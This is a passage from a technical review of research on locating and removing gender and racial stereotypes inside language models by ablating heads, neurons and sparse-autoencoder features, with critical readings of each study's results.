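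The evidence that these heads carry a stereotype is weaker. The ranking averages a head's sensitivity over both pronouns instead of comparing them, so a head that helps predict any pronoun will score highly. The four directions come from swapping "he" and "she", which differ in gender by definition. Jahan also used WinoBias for the ranking, the repair and the main test. On StereoSet, the rate of stereotyped choices moved 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points further from 50% in BERT, GPT-2 and distilled GPT-2. The 20 heads are also not a small part of the network, since they make up 14% of the heads in BERT or GPT-2 and 28% in the distilled models.

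Hossain, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inclusive Language Models*, also avoid switching heads off completely. They scale down each head according to how strongly its activations correlate with biased shifts in the model's predictions, then lightly fine-tune the model. Across five models, they report that bias fell by up to 37% on BBQ, 32% on StereoSet and 33% on CrowS-Pairs, while MMLU performance improved by up to 10%. These are best cases, and the fine-tuning could explain part of the gain, particularly on MMLU.

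In a later audit, *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) reproduced a related method, DiffHeads, and found no benefit. DiffHeads scores heads on whole answers to questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. An answer counts as unfair if it picks a group and fair if it declines. The method then ablates heads that score highly on unfair answers but not on fair ones. Its original description is ambiguous, so Alam tried two versions in both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which gave four sets of about ten heads each. Ablating three of the sets raised the rate of unfair answers by 1 to 11 percentage points. Ablating the fourth lowered it by 13 points, but 25 of the 80 answers had become impossible to classify.

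Alam also ablated the heads that scored highly on fair answers but not on unfair ones. In the main runs, 21 answers changed from declining to picking a group and none changed the other way, so the experiment could detect an effect. Random sets of heads from the same layers produced unfair rates from 64% to 100% in Qwen, which makes comparison with a single random set almost useless. Alam chose the heads using 60 questions, compared with 2,516 in the original work, and ran compressed versions of the models, so a full-scale replication might still find heads that work.

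### Why the studies disagree

Much of the pattern is explained by whether the score separates neurons that increase bias from neurons that reduce it. The methods of Liu and colleagues, Yu and Ananiadou, and Lin and colleagues all select neurons that increase a bias or the probability of a biased word, and all three report reductions. Martra and colleagues' score doesn't make this distinction. Neither does a neuron's usefulness to D'Souza's probe, because a neuron that responds only to anti-stereotypes helps the probe as much as one that responds only to stereotypes. Liu and colleagues also ran a simple check that the later neuron studies could have copied. In FairBERTa, a version of RoBERTa trained on more balanced text, zeroing the neurons for one gender stereotype reduced the gap by 23%, and doubling their activations increased it by 29%.

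These studies provide little direct evidence that other parts of the model compensate when a component is switched off, although this is a popular explanation for weak effects. Martra and colleagues zeroed the neuron with the highest religion score in Llama-3.2-1B, found that BBQ scores hardly changed, and concluded that the circuit compensates for the loss. But this neuron is in the last layer, followed only by a final normalization and the output step, so no later component could have reacted. Either other neurons were already supplying the same signal, or this one never had much effect.

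D'Souza proposes the first of these possibilities, that many neurons jointly support a bias direction in the residual stream, so zeroing a few hundred leaves most of it intact. D'Souza also suggests that single neurons represent several unrelated concepts, so ablating them removes only a fraction of the bias and damages other functions. Ablating Yu and Ananiadou's two layer-2 neurons clearly caused such damage. But language scores in D'Souza's experiment fell by less than 0.2 points, so shared neurons can't fully explain that result.

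The measured effect of a single edit can also depend on the benchmark. In Llama-3.1, the gap method reduced the WinoBias gap from 25.3 to 14.6 points but did not change the StereoSet gender score. Benchmarks don't explain every conflict, though, since Liu and colleagues and D'Souza both used StereoSet and got opposite results. They used different models and scores, and nobody has yet compared the scoring methods on one model with the same number of neurons, the same benchmark and a large set of random controls.

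## Finding dictionary features that carry stereotypes

D'Souza suggested that neuron edits are weak partly because single neurons represent several unrelated concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the usual reason for this. A language model represents far more concepts than its activation vectors have numbers, so the concepts have to share those numbers. For example, a model with only two neurons could still represent three concepts if each had its own direction, 120 degrees from the others:

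nursing = (1, 0), France = (−0.5, 0.87), cricket = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron responds to all three concepts and the second to two, so ablating either one disturbs more than one concept. But if texts rarely involve more than one of the three, the two activations together are still enough to identify the concept. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for the directions in activation space that correspond to individual concepts.

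### Rewriting an activation as a sum of features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector *x* as a weighted sum:

*x* = *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*v*ₙ + *b* + error

Each *v* is a fixed direction, called a feature, and the full set of features is called a dictionary. Each *f* is that feature's activation, which is zero or positive. The vector *b* is constant, and the error is the part that the sum does not reproduce. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries for every layer of Pythia-70M, a small model whose residual stream has 512 numbers. Each dictionary had 32,768 features, 64 times that number, but only about 50 to 110 were active on an average token in the residual stream.

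The autoencoder has two halves. The encoder computes the activations from *x*, and the decoder adds up the features to give a reconstruction, *x̂*. Training adjusts both to minimize

‖*x* − *x̂*‖ + λ(|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + … + |*f*ₙ|)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Raising λ gives fewer active features but a larger reconstruction error. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. They label each feature after training by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

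Features are easier to label than neurons. Machine-learning researchers rated how interpretable both were from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 33 and random features 53. Among the units that mattered most to the classifier described next, neurons averaged 36 and features 82.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used these features in a debiasing method called SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They tested it on Bias in Bios, a set of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could do equally well by learning profession or gender. SHIFT then works as follows:

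1. Train a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's residual stream, averaged over all the words of each biography.
2. Use integrated gradients to estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's loss, and keep those above a threshold. This left a circuit of 67 features.
3. Have a person inspect each feature and decide whether it is relevant to profession. One feature was active on "RN" and "nurse", so it stayed. Another was active on female-related words in women's biographies and promoted "husband" and "née", so it went. The person judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant.
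4. Set those 55 features to zero whenever the model runs.
5. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies with the features still off.

The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender instead of their profession, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives profession accuracy for the group where it was lowest.

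| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Classifier based on 20 profession keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features ablated, chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
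| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, although it never used balanced labels. Marks and colleagues also tried the procedure with neurons, but gave up because they couldn't tell what the neurons did.

However, many of the 67 features just detect gendered pronouns and names. The blog post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* reports that ablating only the 10 features in the embeddings, before the first layer, gives 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% for the worst group. Ablating only the other 45 gives 84% and 58.5%. The post also describes a baseline without an autoencoder, which deletes pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and then trains a classifier on layer 1. This baseline reached 93.7% overall and 89.2% for the worst group, about the same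 as SHIFT with retraining. On the layer that Marks and colleagues used, it reached only 86.5%, so whether it matches SHIFT depends on the layer.

A reply to the post accepts the criticism but points out that deleting words requires knowing about the unwanted correlation in advance, while SHIFT can expose one that nobody has noticed. That would be an advantage, but this experiment doesn't test it, because the researchers built the correlation into the data and so already knew about it. The experiment also provides little evidence about the stereotype in "The nurse said that". The classifier mostly used words that state a person's gender to predict a profession, while the stereotype involves predicting a gender from a profession.

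Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human inspector with a language model and extended the test to Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google, and to Amazon reviews. They score an edit by the share of the possible improvement it achieves:

score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

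By this formula, SHIFT without retraining scores 0.86 in the table above, and the neuron edit scores 0.44. Newer types of autoencoder did better than the type Marks and colleagues used, and a dictionary for a single layer could be enough. The automated inspector agreed only moderately with human labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 1 is perfect agreement). But scores with and without its filtering correlated at 0.81, so its mistakes may not matter much.

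All these edits change a classifier built on a language model, whereas Shan and Mueller ablated features to change the language model's own demographic associations.

### Input features and output features

Most researchers choose features by the text that activates them, but Anthropic's feature-steering study found that this text does not reliably predict how a feature affects the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) later distinguished input features, which detect patterns in the text, from output features, which make particular words more likely.

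They start by converting a feature's direction into logits, as if it were the final residual stream, and listing the 20 tokens with the highest scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. To get the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without a large boost to the feature. For each run, they take the listed token that the model ranks highest and calculate

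(1 − *r*/*V*) · *p*

Here *r* is the token's rank among all possible next tokens, *V* is the vocabulary size, and *p* is the token's probability. The output score is the value with the boost minus the value without it.

One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma-2 model was active on "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Strongly boosting this feature made the model continue "She saw a" by repeating "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Moderately boosting it made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

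Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models. Input features were concentrated in the first half of the layers and output features in the last third, and few features scored highly on both measures. Someone who looks for a stereotype by collecting features that are active on "nurse" will therefore find many that do little to make "she" more likely. The output score detects only features that directly promote their own listed words, so it could miss a middle-layer feature that affects the pronoun through later attention heads.

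In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) tested how well a feature's activation predicts its effect on stereotyping. They used questions such as whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone, and kept the features whose activations differed most between the stereotyped answer and the alternative. In one dictionary for Llama-3.1 8B, 139 of these features already had labels, and 123 of those labels matched the social category being tested, such as age or disability.

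Ablating these features had much less consistent effects. Tumurchuluun and colleagues ablated features one at a time and measured bias on a separate benchmark in English, Spanish and Dutch. With the same Llama dictionary, bias fell in 62.5% of the tests, and the reduction was statistically significant in 9.6% of all tests. For disability, ablation increased bias by an average of 0.28 with this dictionary but reduced it by 0.09 with a dictionary for Gemma-2 9B. With the other three dictionaries, reductions were significant in only 1.8% to 4.3% of the tests. If the tests used the usual two-sided 5% threshold, about 2.5% would show a significant reduction by chance.

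The results also depend on the dictionary, even for the same model. A second dictionary for Llama-3.1 8B gave an average change in bias of almost exactly zero, compared with −0.055 for the first. The first has about 50 features active at a time and the second has almost 11,000, so removing one feature from the second takes away a much smaller part of the activation. The two dictionaries also differ in their training text, so sparsity may not be the whole explanation.

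### Race features in clinical notes

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for features that predict whether a hospital patient is Black or white. They ran discharge summaries through two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and trained a probe on each feature's highest activation in each note. Only 4.3% of the notes mention race. In both models, the most predictive feature was one for African-American identity. That feature alone gave an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

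This feature was active on "African American" and on conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension. It was also active on cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. A single feature can therefore combine a group, a medical fact about the group and a stigma attached to it. The existing labels came from general text and would not have revealed such associations reliably. For example, one feature labelled as vehicle maintenance and repairs was active on heart valve replacements.

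Ahsan and Wallace then boosted the Black feature while the models read summaries of 500 hospital stays and judged whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Boosting a feature for white identity changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' explanations mentioned race as a reason. The increase is large partly because Ahsan and Wallace chose the boost strength that maximized the share of "yes" answers relative to perplexity. The contrast with the white feature is better evidence, provided they tuned both features the same way.

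Ablating the Black feature helped with a simple task. Asked to invent a patient with a given condition, the models made the patient Black far too often:

- For cocaine abuse, ablation reduced the share of Black patients from 88% to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it to 64%.
- For gestational hypertension, ablation reduced it from 85% to 52%, and the instruction to 71%.
- For uterine fibroids, ablation reduced it from 99% to 73%, and the instruction to 84%.

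Ablation had much less effect on realistic tasks. Ahsan and Wallace added either "African-American" or "white" to real notes and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of a condition. They also asked whether patients in a set of written scenarios should receive pain medication. The bias score was the difference between the Black and white versions in the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". Ablating every race feature they had found reduced the score by only 0.05 from 0.51 for fibroids and by 0.03 from 0.18 for gestational hypertension, and did not change it in the other three tests. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the score in four of the five tests but overcorrected in the fifth.

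Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is more dispersed and more entangled with clinical concepts in complex tasks. The difference between input and output features may also contribute to the weak result. To invent a patient, the model has to write the patient's race, which a race feature can promote directly. In the risk tasks, race is already in the text and could affect the answer through features that nobody would label as racial. Ablating race features in five layers at once did not help either, so choosing the wrong layer probably does not fully explain the weak result.

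### Combining features into one bias axis

Setting a feature to zero removes its decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the encoder's weights, which determine when a feature activates. The researchers tested their select-and-project method on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, so their results may not carry over to language models.

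The method first selects the features whose encoder outputs differ most between pictures of men and pictures of women. A classifier then learns to predict gender from those features, and its weights *w* combine their encoder directions *e* into a single bias axis:

*v* = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*e*ₖ

Finally, the method removes the part of each image's embedding that lies along this axis, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with word embeddings.

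An optional step, interpolation, adjusts the encoder weights before the projection to protect performance on the original task. The table shows results for a set of celebrity photographs. KL divergence measures how far the gender balance of retrieved images is from that of the whole collection, and 0 is ideal. The last column shows how well a hair-colour classifier performs on its worst group, where 0.5 is chance.

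| Edit | KL divergence | Worst-group performance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Selected features set to zero | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Projection using decoder weights | 0.067 | 0.652 |
| Projection using encoder weights | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Encoder projection with interpolation | 0.079 | 0.752 |

With the same features selected, encoder weights removed more bias than decoder weights, though this does not mean they describe the concept better. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that decoder directions represent a concept more naturally, because a direction that detects it well may also reflect other signals. It can still make sense to target whatever detects a concept when the goal is to remove it.

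The version that preserves performance reduced the KL divergence by only 30%. Bărbălau and colleagues report an improvement of up to 3.2 times over using autoencoders conventionally, but their conventional baseline scored 0.260, more than twice the unedited model's bias. An earlier projection method that needs no autoencoder scored 0.071, slightly better than 0.079. Their best result, 0.010, came from combining select-and-project with another debiasing method, which scored 0.019 on its own.

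### What a dictionary can miss

A stereotype may lie partly in the dictionary's reconstruction error, which no feature captures. In Marks and colleagues' dictionaries, this error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in activations. Replacing Pythia-70M's residual stream with its reconstruction at a single layer raised the model's loss by 0.24 to 0.58, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.3 to 1.8. Marks and colleagues therefore add the error back when they ablate features, so any bias in the error remains after the edit. Tumurchuluun and colleagues' formula leaves the error out. Unless their baseline also left it out, some of the changes they measured may come from removing the error rather than the feature.

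Even a dictionary with a small error may have no feature for the concept in question. Jørgensen and Hansen note that the learned features may not be exhaustive, and researchers who examined mortgage decisions found no race features. Sparse autoencoders also can't represent negative amounts of a feature, because their activations must be zero or positive. Bărbălau and colleagues cite an analysis which found that steering vectors can contain meaningful negative amounts of a feature.

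A steering vector built from a difference of means avoids these problems because it requires no reconstruction. But it needs labelled examples, and it mixes together everything that differs between the two sets of texts. The steering benchmark AxBench compares the two approaches by how well they make a model write about a chosen concept while staying fluent and following instructions. The table gives scores, which range from 0 to 2, for two layers of Gemma-2 9B.

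| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Difference of means | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Features, original AxBench result | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Features, Arad and colleagues, no selection | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Features, Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

Arad and colleagues report that selecting output features gives a two- to threefold improvement over the original AxBench result. The improvement over their own run without selection is smaller, about 1.9 times at layer 20 and 1.2 times at layer 31. The average after selection also seems to cover only the concepts whose features passed the threshold, which would give features an advantage over the difference of means. Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled data to select features and scored close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but prompting still did better.

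AxBench tests whether a method can add a concept such as baseball to a text, which is easier to check than whether it has removed a stereotype. Ahsan and Wallace tested removal, but they compared their race features only with prompting, so it is unknown whether a difference of means would have reduced the racial gaps in their clinical tasks further.

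## Separating definitional gender from stereotypical gender

An edit can weaken the link between "nurse" and "she" without breaking the one between "mother" and "she" only if the two links depend on at least partly different components.

### Words that are hard to sort

The strength of a model's preference for "he" or "she" after seeing a noun doesn't show whether the preference comes from the noun's definition or from a stereotype. *Don't Forget About Pronouns* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2022) scored nouns in three masked language models (two sizes of BERT and a small ELECTRA model). The score is the change in the log ratio of the probabilities of "he" and "she" when the model sees the noun instead of a blank, so negative scores mean female. Averaged over the three models, "actress" scored −2.24, "nurse" −1.84 and "nun" −1.35, so the stereotype about nurses had more influence than the definition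 of "nun". Similarly, the stereotypically male "carpenter" scored 0.87, higher than the 0.71 for "waiter", which is male by definition.

Researchers sort gendered words by hand as definitional or stereotypical, and they don't always agree. Limisiewicz and Mareček treat "maid" as female by definition, while Veloso and Schütze list it as a stereotype. Veloso and Schütze also count the adjectives "feminine" and "masculine" as stereotyped, though most readers would call them definitional.

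A name such as "Mary" fits neither group well. It is female by convention, but its meaning doesn't rule out a man called Mary. Veloso and Schütze count names as definitional but acknowledge that a guess based on a name can be wrong. Names may also help spread stereotypes. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) reports that professions clustered by gender slightly less after masking typical male and female names than after removing gendered words.

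The most difficult case is a text that mentions "the nurse" and later refers to the nurse as "he". A good model should then use "his". Bolukbasi and colleagues used a fixed list of words to preserve definitional gender, but no list can do that here, because "nurse" is gender-neutral in general but refers to a man in this text.

### The first attempt to separate the two signals

Limisiewicz and Mareček worked with sentences like "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she was caring". Hiding only the pronoun shows how the noun's stereotype affects the model's choice of pronoun. Hiding only the noun shows how the pronoun's gender affects the model's choice of noun. They trained a probe for each direction, which tries to satisfy

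‖*s* ⊙ *R*(*h* − *h*₀) − *i*‖ ≈ *g*

For the stereotype probe, *h* is the model's vector at the hidden pronoun when the noun is visible, and *h*₀ is the same vector when the noun is hidden too. *R* rotates the difference into a new coordinate system, *s* scales each coordinate separately, and *i* is a constant offset. The length of the result should match the noun's gender score *g*. Length here can be negative, to allow for female scores. The definitional probe uses the same rotation but has its own *s*, so the two probes can be compared coordinate by coordinate.

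Training pushed most of the numbers in *s* to almost zero, so the stereotype probe used only 18 to 80 of the 256 to 1,024 coordinates, depending on the model. Limisiewicz and Mareček then built two filters. The plain filter erases every coordinate that the stereotype probe used. The selective filter erases the same coordinates except those that the definitional probe relied on more heavily.

The table shows the effect of filtering only the last layer. The noun columns give mean squared gender scores. Ideally, the first column stays high and the second falls. The last two columns show how often the model correctly filled in a hidden male or female pronoun in paragraphs about people, most of them named in the text.

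| Model and filter | Definitional nouns | Neutral nouns | Male pronouns | Female pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, none | 6.18 | 0.50 | 75.2% | 71.2% |
| Plain | 2.91 | 0.14 | 73.3% | 53.1% |
| Selective | 3.78 | 0.18 | 73.4% | 58.4% |
| BERT large, none | 1.36 | 0.10 | 81.6% | 78.1% |
| Plain | 0.70 | 0.05 | 75.7% | 62.4% |
| Selective | 1.16 | 0.06 | 78.2% | 72.6% |
| ELECTRA, none | 1.36 | 0.37 | 68.0% | 62.4% |
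| Plain | 0.10 | 0.12 | 73.1% | 28.0% |
| Selective | 0.90 | 0.19 | 75.7% | 64.2% |

In ELECTRA, the plain filter removed 93% of the squared score for words like "actress" but only 66% for neutral nouns, so the coordinates chosen for the stereotype carried even more of the definitional signal. Accuracy on female pronouns fell from 62.4% to 28.0% while accuracy on male pronouns rose, which suggests that the filtered model defaulted to "he". Testing only neutral nouns would have shown the reduction in stereotyping but missed the damage to definitional gender.

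In ELECTRA, the selective filter kept about two thirds of the definitional score, halved the score for neutral nouns and slightly improved both pronoun accuracies. This is evidence that definitional and stereotypical gender are partly separable. However, the score is squared, so halving it shrinks a typical noun's unsquared score by less than a third. In both BERT models, the selective filter still reduced accuracy on female pronouns.

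The probes measured the stereotype at the position of a hidden pronoun and definitional gender at the position of a hidden noun, so some of the difference between the two sets of coordinates may reflect the difference between predicting a pronoun and predicting a noun. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), a later study of a Dutch BERT model, also found gender spread over several dimensions, five of which could each predict it fairly accurately alone. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil later tried to separate definitional from stereotypical gender in text generation and translation.

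### A benchmark that scores both kinds of gender

Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar (2023), in *DiFair*, built a test that penalizes a model for losing definitional gender as well as for stereotyping. It has 2,506 sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit, each with one gendered word hidden. In 984 of them the rest of the sentence reveals the gender, and in 1,522 it does not. For each sentence, they take the gap between the probabilities of the most likely male word and the most likely female word:

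specific score = average gap on sentences that reveal the gender

neutral score = 1 − average gap on the other sentences

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is low if either is low. A model with no gender preferences has a perfect neutral score and an overall score of zero. The best model tested scored 70.0 out of 100, and a human annotator scored 93.9.

They then applied five debiasing methods, none of which targets specific components. Counterfactual augmentation trains the model on extra text with the gendered words swapped. Auto-Debias trains it to give similar predictions for both genders on automatically chosen prompts. Dropout randomly disables more of the network than usual during training.

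| Model | Specific | Neutral | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 58.0 | 63.9 | 60.8 |
| with counterfactual augmentation | 34.1 | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| with Auto-Debias | 13.9 | 91.8 | 24.2 |
| with dropout | 55.2 | 68.6 | 61.2 |
| BERT large | 64.8 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| with dropout | 19.7 | 91.1 | 32.4 |
| RoBERTa base | 58.0 | 73.4 | 64.8 |
| with dropout | 57.3 | 78.9 | 66.4 |

Only 3 of the 15 combinations of model and method in the main results improved the overall score. All three used dropout, which also produced one of the worst results, in BERT large. Most methods made the models fairer on neutral sentences largely by making them less certain about gender everywhere.

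The specific score is also flawed because it uses the size of the gap and ignores its direction, so a model that confidently calls a mother "he" scores as well as one that calls her "she". The score could therefore miss errors like ELECTRA's shift towards "he" after the plain filter.

### Shared circuits in GKnow

DiFair showed that debiasing often damages a model's knowledge of definitional gender, but it did not identify which components are responsible. Veloso and Schütze studied that question in two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. Their benchmark, GKnow, varies both the clue a prompt gives about a person's gender and the answer the model has to produce. There are five types of each (pronoun, gender word, name, definitional noun and stereotyped word), and each type of clue is paired with the four other types of answer, giving 20 categories. The full set has 91,490 prompts, of which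 they used 6,992.

Most of the analysis covers the eight categories where the answer is a pronoun or a gender word. In the other twelve, the expected answer had an average probability below 0.3%, too low to study reliably.

| Clue | Prompt for a pronoun | Prompt for a gender word |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | | "She identifies as" |
| Gender word | "The woman is nice, isn't" | |
| Name | "Mary is nice, isn't" | "Mary identifies as" |
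| Definitional noun | "The sister is nice, isn't" | "The sister identifies as" |
| Stereotyped word | "The nurse is nice, isn't" | "The nurse identifies as" |

For each category, they ranked the edges with Hanna and colleagues' integrated-gradients method and kept the smallest circuit that reproduced at least 80% of the behaviour. They tested circuit sizes in steps of 10,000 edges, less than 1% of the edges in either model. They then measured how well each circuit reproduced the behaviour on the other categories' prompts, which they call cross-task faithfulness.

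In Llama, the circuit for stereotyped words had a faithfulness of 1.0 on prompts like "She identifies as". It reproduced the model's use of an explicit pronoun completely, although the researchers had selected it on prompts about nurses and nurturing people. Circuits for definitional nouns also worked well on stereotyped prompts. (A circuit can do better on another category than that category's own circuit does, because the search stops at 80%.)

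The 1.0 is an unusual result. On average, circuits for gender words had a faithfulness of 0.77 on gender-word prompts and 0.73 on pronoun prompts. Circuits for definitional nouns transferred best and those for names worst.

The method also makes overlap more likely. The contrast prompts replaced words like "nurse" with words like "male", so the stereotype circuits had to carry definitional gender as well, as in the experiment by Vig and colleagues. Veloso and Schütze also did not test a circuit for an unrelated task, such as naming capitals, on the gender prompts, so it is unclear how much of the 0.77 is related to gender.

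### Ablating neurons in GKnow

In the neuron experiment, which doesn't depend on contrast prompts, Veloso and Schütze used integrated gradients to find the neurons that contributed most to gender words on stereotyped prompts, and set the top 10 or 50 to zero. The table shows how Llama divided its probability between the expected answer, the opposite gender and a neutral answer ("they" or "person").

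| Prompts | Neurons zeroed | Expected | Opposite | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 0 | 67.7% | 28.9% | 3.4% |
| | 10 | 63.6% | 26.4% | 10.0% |
| | 50 | 47.0% | 23.8% | 29.2% |
| Definitional | 0 | 91.5% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| | 10 | 90.1% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| | 50 | 79.9% | 12.4% | 7.8% |

Zeroing 50 neurons reduced the expected answer by 20.6 points on stereotyped prompts and by 11.6 points on definitional ones. The larger drop on stereotyped prompts suggests that the two kinds of gender overlap only partly. Veloso and Schütze describe them as severely entangled, but these two figures alone would support a milder description.

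However, the comparison depends on the scale. A probability of 91.5% is close to the maximum, where the same influence from a neuron changes it less. In log-odds (the logarithm of the expected share divided by the rest), the drop is about 0.86 for stereotyped prompts and 1.00 for definitional ones. The difference is even bigger in the ratio of the expected to the opposite gender, which fell from 2.3 to 2.0 on stereotyped prompts and from 12.8 to 6.5 on definitional ones. The edit made Llama much more likely to say "they" or "person" about a nurse, but it weakened the choice between male and female mostly on definitional prompts, where that choice was correct.

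The Olmo results are weaker evidence for partial overlap. When Veloso and Schütze set 50 neurons to their average activation instead of zero, the expected answer in Olmo fell by 13.9 points on stereotyped prompts and 32.5 points on definitional ones. In Llama, the same gentler edit lowered it by 6.1 and 3.3 points, respectively.

Two controls strengthen the case for sharing. Zeroing 50 random neurons in Llama changed the expected answer by at most 0.02 points, so the effect comes from these particular neurons. Zeroing 50 neurons that ranked highly only for stereotyped prompts changed it by 0.3 points, in the wrong direction. The search thus found stereotype-only neurons, but zeroing them had almost no effect, and the neurons with a real effect also ranked highly for other categories.

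Some of this sharing is unavoidable because "she" is the same word after "mother" and after "nurse", so any component that raises its score just before the output will do so in both cases. One of Olmo's shared neurons is in the last layer, and "she", "her", "herself" and "woman" are among the words whose scores it lowers most. Overlap at this stage doesn't show whether the model also uses the same components earlier to infer that a nurse or a mother is likely to be female.

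The edit damaged grammar as well as gender. After "The nurse is nice, isn't", the next word should be a pronoun. Zeroing just five neurons in Olmo cut the number of personal pronouns among its ten most likely next words, counted over all such prompts, from 308 to 130. The number of base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344.

A benchmark of stereotypes alone would hide most of this, because it counts any fall in the expected answer as progress. On DiFair, zeroing 10 neurons in Llama reduced the gender gap from 45.6 to 40.3 points on sentences that reveal the gender and from 6.5 to 5.8 on neutral ones. Only the first change, the harmful one, was statistically significant, though the samples were small (49 and 63 sentences).

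### Removing bias while keeping name recognition

Shan and Mueller reached a more hopeful conclusion by ablating dictionary features in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model lists of eight words and asked it to write a race or gender after each name, and a race, gender or level of education after each occupation. They wanted to remove the bias of labelling occupations unevenly by race or gender while keeping the model's ability to label names correctly.

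They used 400 names, 50 for each combination of four races and two genders, and 41 occupations, each of which appeared eight times. They then chose up to 100 features per layer in four ways:

- Attribution selects the features that contribute most to the label, estimated with integrated gradients.
- Correlation selects the features whose activity best tracks a demographic group.
- Intersection keeps only features that are on both lists.
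- Non-overlap keeps the attribution features that are not on the correlation list.

The table shows the main results for three of these methods. The bias score is the KL divergence from an even split between the labels, and the percentage is the change in that score from the unedited model.

| Features selected on | Method | Names labelled correctly | Occupation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of names | None | 87.3% | 0.686 |
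| | Attribution | 88.0% | 0.644 (−6.1%) |
| | Correlation | 87.5% | 0.656 (−4.4%) |
| | Intersection | 87.5% | 0.688 (+0.3%) |
| Race of names | None | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| | Attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 (−34.2%) |
| | Correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 (+23.6%) |
| | Intersection | 95.1% | 1.784 (+96.0%) |
| Race of occupations | Attribution | 94.3% | 0.700 (−23.1%) |
| | Correlation | 81.1% | 1.011 (+11.1%) |

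Attribution cut gender bias by 6.1% while name recognition improved by 0.8% relative to its starting value. It cut race bias by 34.2% while name recognition fell by 2.1%, again in relative terms. These figures are the basis for the conclusion that the model's stereotypes and its knowledge of groups rely on independent mechanisms.

The gender result is much smaller than the 6.1% average fall in KL divergence suggests, because it amounts to about three changed answers out of 328. If all eight answers for an occupation agree, its KL divergence is 1 bit, and changing one answer lowers it by 0.54 bits. Shan and Mueller report that drop for CEO and for supervisor. They report a drop of 0.59 bits for cook, which is consistent with one changed answer out of seven valid ones. These three occupations account for nearly all of the average fall.

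The race result is more substantial but uneven. Bias fell sharply for engineers, developers, sheriffs and cashiers, and rose for janitors, carpenters and counselors. The score also excludes invalid answers, and in the race and occupations category only 73.6% of answers were valid labels on average across the four methods.

Ablating the education features found by attribution raised the divergence from US labour statistics by 75.5%, because the edited model gave almost everyone a bachelor's degree. Before the edit, the model gave 75% of counselors a master's degree; afterwards, it gave 86% of them a bachelor's. Ablating the features found by correlation lowered the divergence by 30.7%, but also removed some legitimate knowledge. The share of lawyers with a doctorate fell from 100% to 43%, although practising law in the US normally requires a doctoral-level law degree.

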